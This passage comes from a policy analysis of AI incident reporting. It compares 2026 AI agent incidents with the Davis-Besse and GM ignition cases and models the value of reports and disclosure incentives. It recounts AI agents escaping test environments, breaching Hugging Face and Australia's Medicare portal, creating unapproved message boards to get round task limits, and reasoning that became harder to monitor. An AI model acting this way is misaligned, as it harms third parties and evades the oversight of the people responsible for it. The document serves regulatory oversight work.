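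Mechanical failures also recur in similar ways, as when valves at Babcock & Wilcox's plants repeatedly stuck open. For cars, NHTSA could divide the number of complaints about a car model by the number of those cars on the road. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the model version, the instructions, the tools and sometimes chance, so two incidents with the same cause may look quite different. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time. Without an agreed method, a rise in reports could mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that companies have started looking harder for incidents.

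The difference is only partial. Agents in both the DseWiki and Hugging Face incidents set up message boards that OpenAI had not approved and used them to get round the limits of their tasks. An official would have needed a record of this behaviour to see the similarity, because a record of only the affected websites would have shown a defaced wiki and a break-in at a technology company. But a behaviour is harder to fix than a part. Wei and Heim observe that engineers can often patch a security flaw, but that a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself.

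Harm is easier to recognise in the older industries than in AI. A car crash leaves visible damage, and someone usually calls the police. NHTSA's experts still misjudged the cause, but they knew that people had died and that airbags had not deployed. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, neither the agency nor, as far as the records show, OpenAI noticed for 54 days. A persuasive model that gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice may leave no single event to report.

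AI incidents are in some ways easier to investigate than car crashes. A developer can keep a complete record of what an agent did and run the same model again on the same task. No investigator could repeat a fatal Cobalt crash hundreds of times to see how often the key slipped. Rerunning the task may not produce the same result, but if the developer has kept the model, the logs and the original setup, repeated runs can give an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

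The volume of reports is also likely to differ. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 consumer complaints in 2014. The EU's AI Office, which has about 36 people in its evaluation unit, will receive far fewer incident reports from developers, but a single report may be based on a thousand agent transcripts. In that respect its work is closer to the NRC's than to NHTSA's, although complaints from the public could also leave it with a large number of reports to sort through, as NHTSA has.

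## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares nine cases from nuclear power, cars and AI. Reading capacity means the staff, skills, tools and access that let an authority judge a report. Delay usually means the time before the authority knew of the problem. In the nuclear plant and ignition switch cases, the authority had reports early, so delay means the time it took to act on them effectively.

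| Case | Power to compel reports | Reading capacity | First detector | Delay | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse valve, 1977 | Yes, including for equipment failures | Skilled engineers, but nobody assigned to compare plants | Plant operators | 18 months, until Three Mile Island | None before the second accident |
| GM ignition switch, 2003–2014 | Yes | 13 screening staff, some untrained in their subject | Drivers and a GM employee | Over ten years from first complaint to recall | None in 2007; GM's recall came in 2014 |
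| Cruise crash, 2023 | Yes, within a day | Sufficient once officials had the full video | Cruise | 11 days to the full video, by California's account | California suspended Cruise's permits |
| DseWiki, May–July 2026 | Doubtful under EU law | About 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit | A volunteer moderator, who took the posts for spam | Unknown; the Commission confirmed a report on 7 September | None announced |
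| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Disputed in the EU and California | The same EU unit; no published AI staff at California's emergency office | Hugging Face | Under three weeks to the Commission's briefing | The Commission demanded information |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April 2026 | Disputed in the EU | The same EU unit | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest | The Commission demanded information |
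| Medicare portal, June 2026 | None | Capable security staff; an AI institute of unknown size | OpenAI | 83 days | The agency fixed the flaw and ministers promised a law |
| UK institute's test runs, July 2026 | None over developers | Strong | The institute | 3 days to detect, 6 more to tell OpenAI | The institute stopped the runs and tightened its controls |
| False visa applications, from May 2026 | No law cited | Federal testers with voluntary access | Anthropic | About four months for the earliest | The White House demanded immediate notice |

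The UK's AI Security Institute was the only authority that detected an AI incident itself, and it was running the test on its own machines. In the other cases, officials relied on a developer, a victim or a bystander to notice.

Legal power alone did not produce a quick response, and the two longest delays occurred under the oldest and firmest reporting duties. This is partly a selection effect, because the Davis-Besse report and the GM complaints are well known for what went wrong later. Regulators have presumably acted on many other reports that nobody had reason to investigate afterwards. The table therefore shows ways that reporting can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

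### Where each chain broke

A report can change a decision only if someone detects the event, judges that the law covers it and sends an adequate account, and officials then understand it and act. Detection failed in the cases of the Medicare breach, Anthropic's three breaches and the visa applications. The developers had the logs for weeks or months before they searched them.

OpenAI detected the DseWiki incident, probably in June, but information about it then stalled inside the company. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Reuters report in which unnamed employees said they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The authorities learned of the Hugging Face breach quickly because the victim went public. California's reporting duty contributed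 nothing because the state's officials concluded that the breach fell below their threshold.

The European threshold is still in dispute. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who has since said that the Commission will not apply the Act's rules while a model is in testing, but that they apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as it did at Hugging Face. Under this interpretation, a developer would not have to report a model that nearly escaped, even if regulators could learn a lot from the attempt.

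Cruise detected its crash, knew it had to report it, and filed a report that left out the most important fact. GM's regulator had several clear descriptions of the faulty switch but did not understand them. At Davis-Besse, some engineers understood the danger well, but nobody was responsible for turning their warning into instructions for other plants.

The AI cases failed mostly at the early steps, while the older ones failed mostly at the later steps. Few reports have reached AI regulators, and no inquiry has yet examined what they did with those, so this difference doesn't show that they are better at the later steps. Better detection would send more reports to the AI Office and its counterparts, and weaknesses in how they read and follow up on reports would then start to show.

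The Commission has already met some of these difficulties. By 1 September it had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). All had answered by early November, so an evaluation unit of about 36 people had more than 30 sets of answers to read. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many there had been, what kinds had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices.

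Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said officials had received incident reports but still lacked an overall view. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that they had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The EU's Code of Practice already requires an incident report to name the model and describe the company's response. So either the reports lacked detail or the office was asking about incidents for which it had no report, and both explanations are plausible.

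### What a skilled reader adds

A simple calculation shows how much a report's value depends on who reads it. The figures are illustrative. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that releasing a dangerous model does society 100 units of harm. Suppose also that restricting any model removes all of its danger but does 15 units of harm, because people lose the use of it.

Without information, the regulator allows every release, because the expected cost of allowing one is 0.1 × 100 = 10, while restricting a model costs 15.

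Suppose each developer files a report, and an official uses the reports to flag models that look dangerous. A skilled official flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. A less skilled official flags 60% of the dangerous models and 50% of the safe ones.

| Step | Skilled reader | Weak reader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all models that are dangerous and flagged | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
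| Share that are safe and flagged | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 0.09 / 0.18 = 50% | 0.06 / 0.51 ≈ 12% |
| Expected cost of releasing a flagged model | 50 | About 12 |
| Best response to a flag | Restrict, at a cost of 15 | Release |
| Average cost of restrictions | 0.18 × 15 = 2.7 | 0 |
| Average cost of dangerous releases | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
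| Total | 3.7 | 10 |
| Value of the report | 10 − 3.7 = 6.3 | 0 |

The developers' reports are the same in both columns. The weak reader learns a little from them, since a flag raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 12%. But restriction makes sense only above 15%, so the flag never changes the decision. A regulator that restricted the flagged models anyway would do worse than one with no reports, with an average loss of 11.65 (7.65 from the restrictions and 4 from the dangerous models it missed).

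A short formula covers other readers. If *t* is the share of dangerous models a reader flags and *f* the share of safe ones, the value of acting on the flags is:

value = 8.5*t* − 13.5*f*

The 8.5 is the 85 saved by catching a dangerous model (100 − 15) multiplied by the one-in-ten chance that a model is dangerous. The 13.5 is the 15 wasted on a false alarm multiplied by the nine-in-ten chance that a model is safe. When the result is negative, the regulator should ignore the flags, and the report is worth nothing. The report is useful only if its reader flags dangerous models at least 1.6 times as often as safe ones.

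That standard is hard to meet. The first screener at the US road safety regulator forwarded a smaller share of complaints about the cars in GM's recall than of complaints in general. Many of those complaints were about other faults, so the comparison does not measure how well he could recognise a bad switch. But a screen with that result gives its users no reason to look harder at the defective cars.

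Incomplete reporting also reduces the value. Suppose developers detect and report only half the dangers, and the regulator allows the other half to be released without suspicion. The skilled reader catches 90% of the reported half, which is 45% of all dangerous models, with as many false alarms as before. The value falls to 8.5 × 0.45 − 13.5 × 0.1, or about 2.5. Moving from half to full reporting is worth about 3.8 with a skilled reader and nothing with a weak one. A legislature that tightens reporting deadlines without paying for skilled readers may therefore gain very little.

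Different assumptions change the numbers and sometimes how the regulator uses the report. If a dangerous release caused a loss of 1,000, a regulator without information would restrict every model, at a loss of 15. The skilled reader would reduce that loss by about 2.3 by identifying models that were safe enough to release. The weak reader would still add nothing. The calculation leaves out the reader's salary, which the regulator has to subtract from the gain.

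It also assumes that the regulator can restrict a model in time, which neither California's emergency office nor the UK's institute has the power to do. A skilled reader without that power can still help by persuading someone else to act, but warning potential victims is usually weaker than restricting the source of the danger.

### What silence means

Authorities will receive no report from most developers most of the time, and they have to decide what to make of that. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer had an incident this year, and that it would report an incident 30% of the time. Assume nobody reports an incident that did not happen. Three outcomes are possible:

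- an incident and a report: 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%
- an incident and no report: 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%
- no incident and no report: 50%

The authority receives no report in 85 of 100 cases, and an incident occurred in 35 of those 85. When there is no report, the chance that an incident occurred is therefore 41%, not much lower than the 50% the authority started with. If the developer would report an incident 90% of the time, the authority would receive no report in 55 of 100 cases, and an incident would have occurred in 5 of those 55, or 9%.

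The reporting rate depends on whether a developer detects an incident, considers it reportable and files a report. A developer that detects 60% of incidents and considers half of those reportable will report 30%, even if it is completely honest. A narrow legal definition lowers the rate just as poor monitoring does. At a reporting rate of 5%, the chance of an incident is still 49% when no report arrives, so the authority learns almost nothing from the absence of reports. California's portal has roughly this problem, as no filing is publicly known.

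Silence from a whole industry is weaker evidence of safety than silence from one company. If ten developers all stay silent and their incidents are independent, the chance that at least one had an incident is 1 − 0.59^10, or more than 99%, at 30% reporting. Even at 90% reporting, it is about 61%.

An authority can roughly estimate the reporting rate by taking the reportable incidents it learns of from the press, customers or whistleblowers and checking how many the developers had already reported. If it learns of ten and developers had reported three, the rate is about 30%. The sample will favour incidents that outsiders can see, and developers are probably more likely to report those, so the true rate may be lower. Virkkunen provided some first evidence of this kind when she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

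### Why a company might volunteer bad news

Some economic theory suggests that companies will reveal what they know even when no law requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says the box holds at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because he would have said seven if it held seven. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Every seller whose box isn't empty therefore gains by speaking.

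Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applies the same reasoning to a regulated firm that chooses which data to show its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect that the firm has withheld something, the regulator should assume the missing information is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

Some disclosures in 2026 fit this. OpenAI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and its safety report would have looked suspicious without a section on the subject. Anthropic reviewed its old tests and disclosed three breaches within days of OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident. Once one developer had admitted to an escape, customers and officials had reason to wonder about any developer that said nothing.

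DseWiki fits Milgrom's argument much less well. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, as reported by Nolan, the company refused to answer. A sceptic of Milgrom's kind would have concluded, correctly, that there were other cases. A buyer who suspects that a box is empty can refuse to pay, but the two legislators could not do much with that conclusion. A regulator is in a similar position to the legislators if the law requires it to prove a violation before it acts.

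The theory also assumes that the reader knows the company has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose quality test sometimes gives no clear result. A seller who learns that his product is bad can stay silent and be mistaken for one who learned nothing, so the buyer can no longer treat silence as proof of low quality. AI developers can often do the same. To the Australian government, OpenAI's silence about the Medicare breach in late August, when it knew about the breach, looked the same as its silence in July, when it seems not to have known.

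The reader's skill also matters. In *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, Fishman and Hagerty (2003) find that a firm may not disclose voluntarily if too few customers would understand the disclosure. They conclude that mandatory rules are most likely for information that is difficult to understand. An AI developer that spends months on an honest evaluation gains little if officials and customers can't distinguish it from a careless one. When readers lack this skill, companies may volunteer less, and what they do send may be less useful. The wide spread of companies' scores in the 2025 transparency index suggests that companies do not yet lose much by staying silent.

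### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

A duty to report what a company knows gives it a reason to know less, which complicates the case these arguments seem to make for a legal duty. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) find that, paradoxically, a seller will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller tested the product and disliked the result, so he might as well test and publish. If the law requires every seller who has tested to publish the results, a silent seller can credibly say that he never tested.

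Polinsky and Shavell (2012) describe the trade-off. A duty to disclose is better for consumers when firms already hold the information. But firms gather more information about risks when they can keep bad results to themselves, which can make voluntary disclosure better overall.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. A developer can search its old logs at a cost of 1, and there is a 20% chance that the search will find an incident. If the developer finds the incident first and deals with it quietly, it has no further costs. If someone else finds it first, the developer loses 20. Without a reporting duty, searching is worthwhile if outsiders have more than a 25% chance of finding any incident in the logs, because at 25% the expected loss avoided (0.2 × 20 × 0.25 = 1) equals the cost of the search. If the developer must also report what it finds, at a cost of 10 in lawyers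 and bad publicity, the expected cost of searching rises to 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, and the threshold rises to 75%.

Economists disagree about whether such an effect justifies a right to stay silent. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. In his model, buyers are the ones who may need the freedom to keep silent. A developer releasing a model is closer to a seller, which favours a duty to disclose. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that when owners know more than others even before they investigate, as developers do, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome, and under certain conditions voluntary disclosure does better. These models all concern sales, where the buyer bears the consequences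 of a bad product. The owners of DseWiki and Hugging Face were harmed by tests rather than by anything they had bought, so the case for letting a developer keep such results private is weaker than in an ordinary sale.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July and August, OpenAI and Anthropic searched enormous numbers of old runs when no Australian law would have required them to report what they found. The theory predicts this under voluntary disclosure. However, the EU's duties already applied, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August, and OpenAI was still searching in October. A reporting duty evidently did not stop a company under intense public scrutiny from searching. It is unknown whether a duty would stop a company that nobody is watching, because there would be no record of a search that never took place.

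Two existing rules clearly reward a developer for knowing less. California requires developers to summarise "any" assessment of internal risk, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The EU's reporting deadlines start only when a provider becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, so a provider that takes longer to find out can report later.

Developers cannot plead ignorance if the law requires them to test as well as report, as the EU's AI Act does. But a company can satisfy a general duty to test with an easy test. To judge whether the testing was thorough enough, the authority needs the same specialists it would need to read the report. Lawmakers can reduce that burden by making the duty narrow and easy to verify. For example, they could require developers to compare every outside address that an agent contacts with a list of the machines it may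 use. An official with modest training could check whether a developer had run that comparison on all its logs. The comparison would probably have caught the Medicare breach and several of the others.

### Lower penalties for companies that report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how large a discount a company needs before it will report itself. Let *s* be the penalty if the authority catches the company, *p* the chance that it does, and *r* the penalty if the company reports first. A company that cares only about the expected cost reports when:

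*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If the penalty is €600 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the company will report if doing so costs it no more than €60 million. For a penalty *s* and a chance of discovery *p*, the discount it needs is *s*(1 − *p*), which is larger when discovery is less likely. The authority should therefore give a large reduction to a company that confesses when there is no evidence against it, and only a small one if investigators are about to find the violation. Setting the reduced penalty *r* equal to *p* × *s* does not weaken deterrence, because the company expects to pay the same amount whether or not it reports.

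Reporting can bring an AI developer bad publicity, legal fees and lost customers as well as fines, and the law can't reduce most of these. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a company with a 10% chance of being caught if it stays silent would save money by reporting only if the report cost it less than $100,000 in total. A large developer could spend that on legal advice alone, so even complete immunity might not persuade it to report. California would do better to raise the penalty or make discovery more likely by protecting whistleblowers, checking logs and hiring people who can spot gaps in reports.

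The cases illustrate several reasons Kaplow and Shavell give for why people still fail to report. The discount for reporting may be too small. Some people underestimate the chance of discovery or the size of the penalty, as may have happened at Cruise, whose managers had a video that officials were bound to obtain eventually. Others do not know what they have done, as was the case with the Medicare breach until August. Others correctly think discovery is unlikely. In June, anyone at OpenAI weighing whether to disclose DseWiki could see that the site's only active moderator was treating the agents as spammers.

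The Moran bill in Congress and the "limited use" protection proposed in Australia both lower *r*, though not to zero, because regulators could still use evidence they found independently. Keeping *r* above zero is sensible, since a company that could avoid any penalty by reporting would have less reason to prevent incidents.

Self-reporting is less likely to save money for AI incidents than in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where the authority doesn't have to investigate people who confess. They show that it saves money only if *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*, where *p* is the chance of investigation, *c* the cost of an investigation and *d* the cost of processing a case. With a 10% chance of investigation, an investigation would have to cost more than nine times as much as processing. A traffic fine might meet that condition, but an AI incident report usually won't, because the authority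 still has to investigate why the AI model misbehaved. The better reason to encourage self-reporting of AI incidents is that early notice can reduce the harm, which the paper mentions only in a footnote about toxic spills.

### What poorly read reports still achieve

The skilled and weak readers in the calculation differ only in whether they improve an immediate decision. Reports can also have effects that do not depend on who reads them first.

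Mandatory reports leave a record for later inquiries. Auditors could show what the US road safety regulator had known about the GM ignition switch because the reports were still in its files. Without them, GM's concealment would have looked like a complete explanation for why the regulator missed the defect. An AI incident report from 2026 could be just as useful in 2030, but only if it identifies the model version and the developer has kept the logs, since investigators can't reconstruct a run from a short written description.

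Reports also create liability for false statements. A company that says nothing can later claim that it did not know about the event or did not think it mattered. Once it has given an account, investigators can compare that account with what they find later. Cruise paid a criminal fine for a false report, even though the officials who received it could not have known what was missing. But EU providers report "to the best of their knowledge", and SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, so a vague report is safer for a company than a precise one. Companies have less room to be vague on a form that requires dates, model versions and yes-or-no answers.

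Writing a report can itself improve safety inside the company, as when US nuclear plants have to search their records for similar earlier events. Someone at an AI developer who has to state a root cause must ask the engineers for one, and a manager who has to sign the statement has a personal reason to check it. The fall in identity theft complaints under data-breach reporting laws is consistent with this, although it could reflect either better habits inside companies or fear of the state attorneys general who received the reports. The effect can weaken as reporting becomes routine, because a company that learns nobody questions its root causes may start copying them from one report to the next.

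Finally, outside experts can use published reports to investigate problems themselves. A researcher defending mandatory disclosure in The Regulatory Review argues that it at least lets many people besides the policymaker see a data problem. Public complaints helped a state trooper connect GM's switch with the airbag failures when the regulator's own staff had not. Volunteers likewise learned from the DseWiki study what to look for, and Axios reported that they kept finding more sites.

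Confidential reports do none of this, and the experts whom companies invite in are not a full substitute. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access and have to weigh how hard they can push. He wanted dozens of independent people with as much time and access as they needed. An authority with a small staff could provide some of this scrutiny by giving incident reports to independent scientists under confidentiality rules. The AI Office's scientific panel is already supporting its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico. The office could also publish a redacted version of each report once the developer had fixed the problem. On 16 November, the office presented an overview of AI incidents to the AI Act's advisory forum, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).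 The forum's members, who represent companies and civil society, could use an overview to see which kinds of incident recur, but they would need the reports themselves to find mistakes in them.
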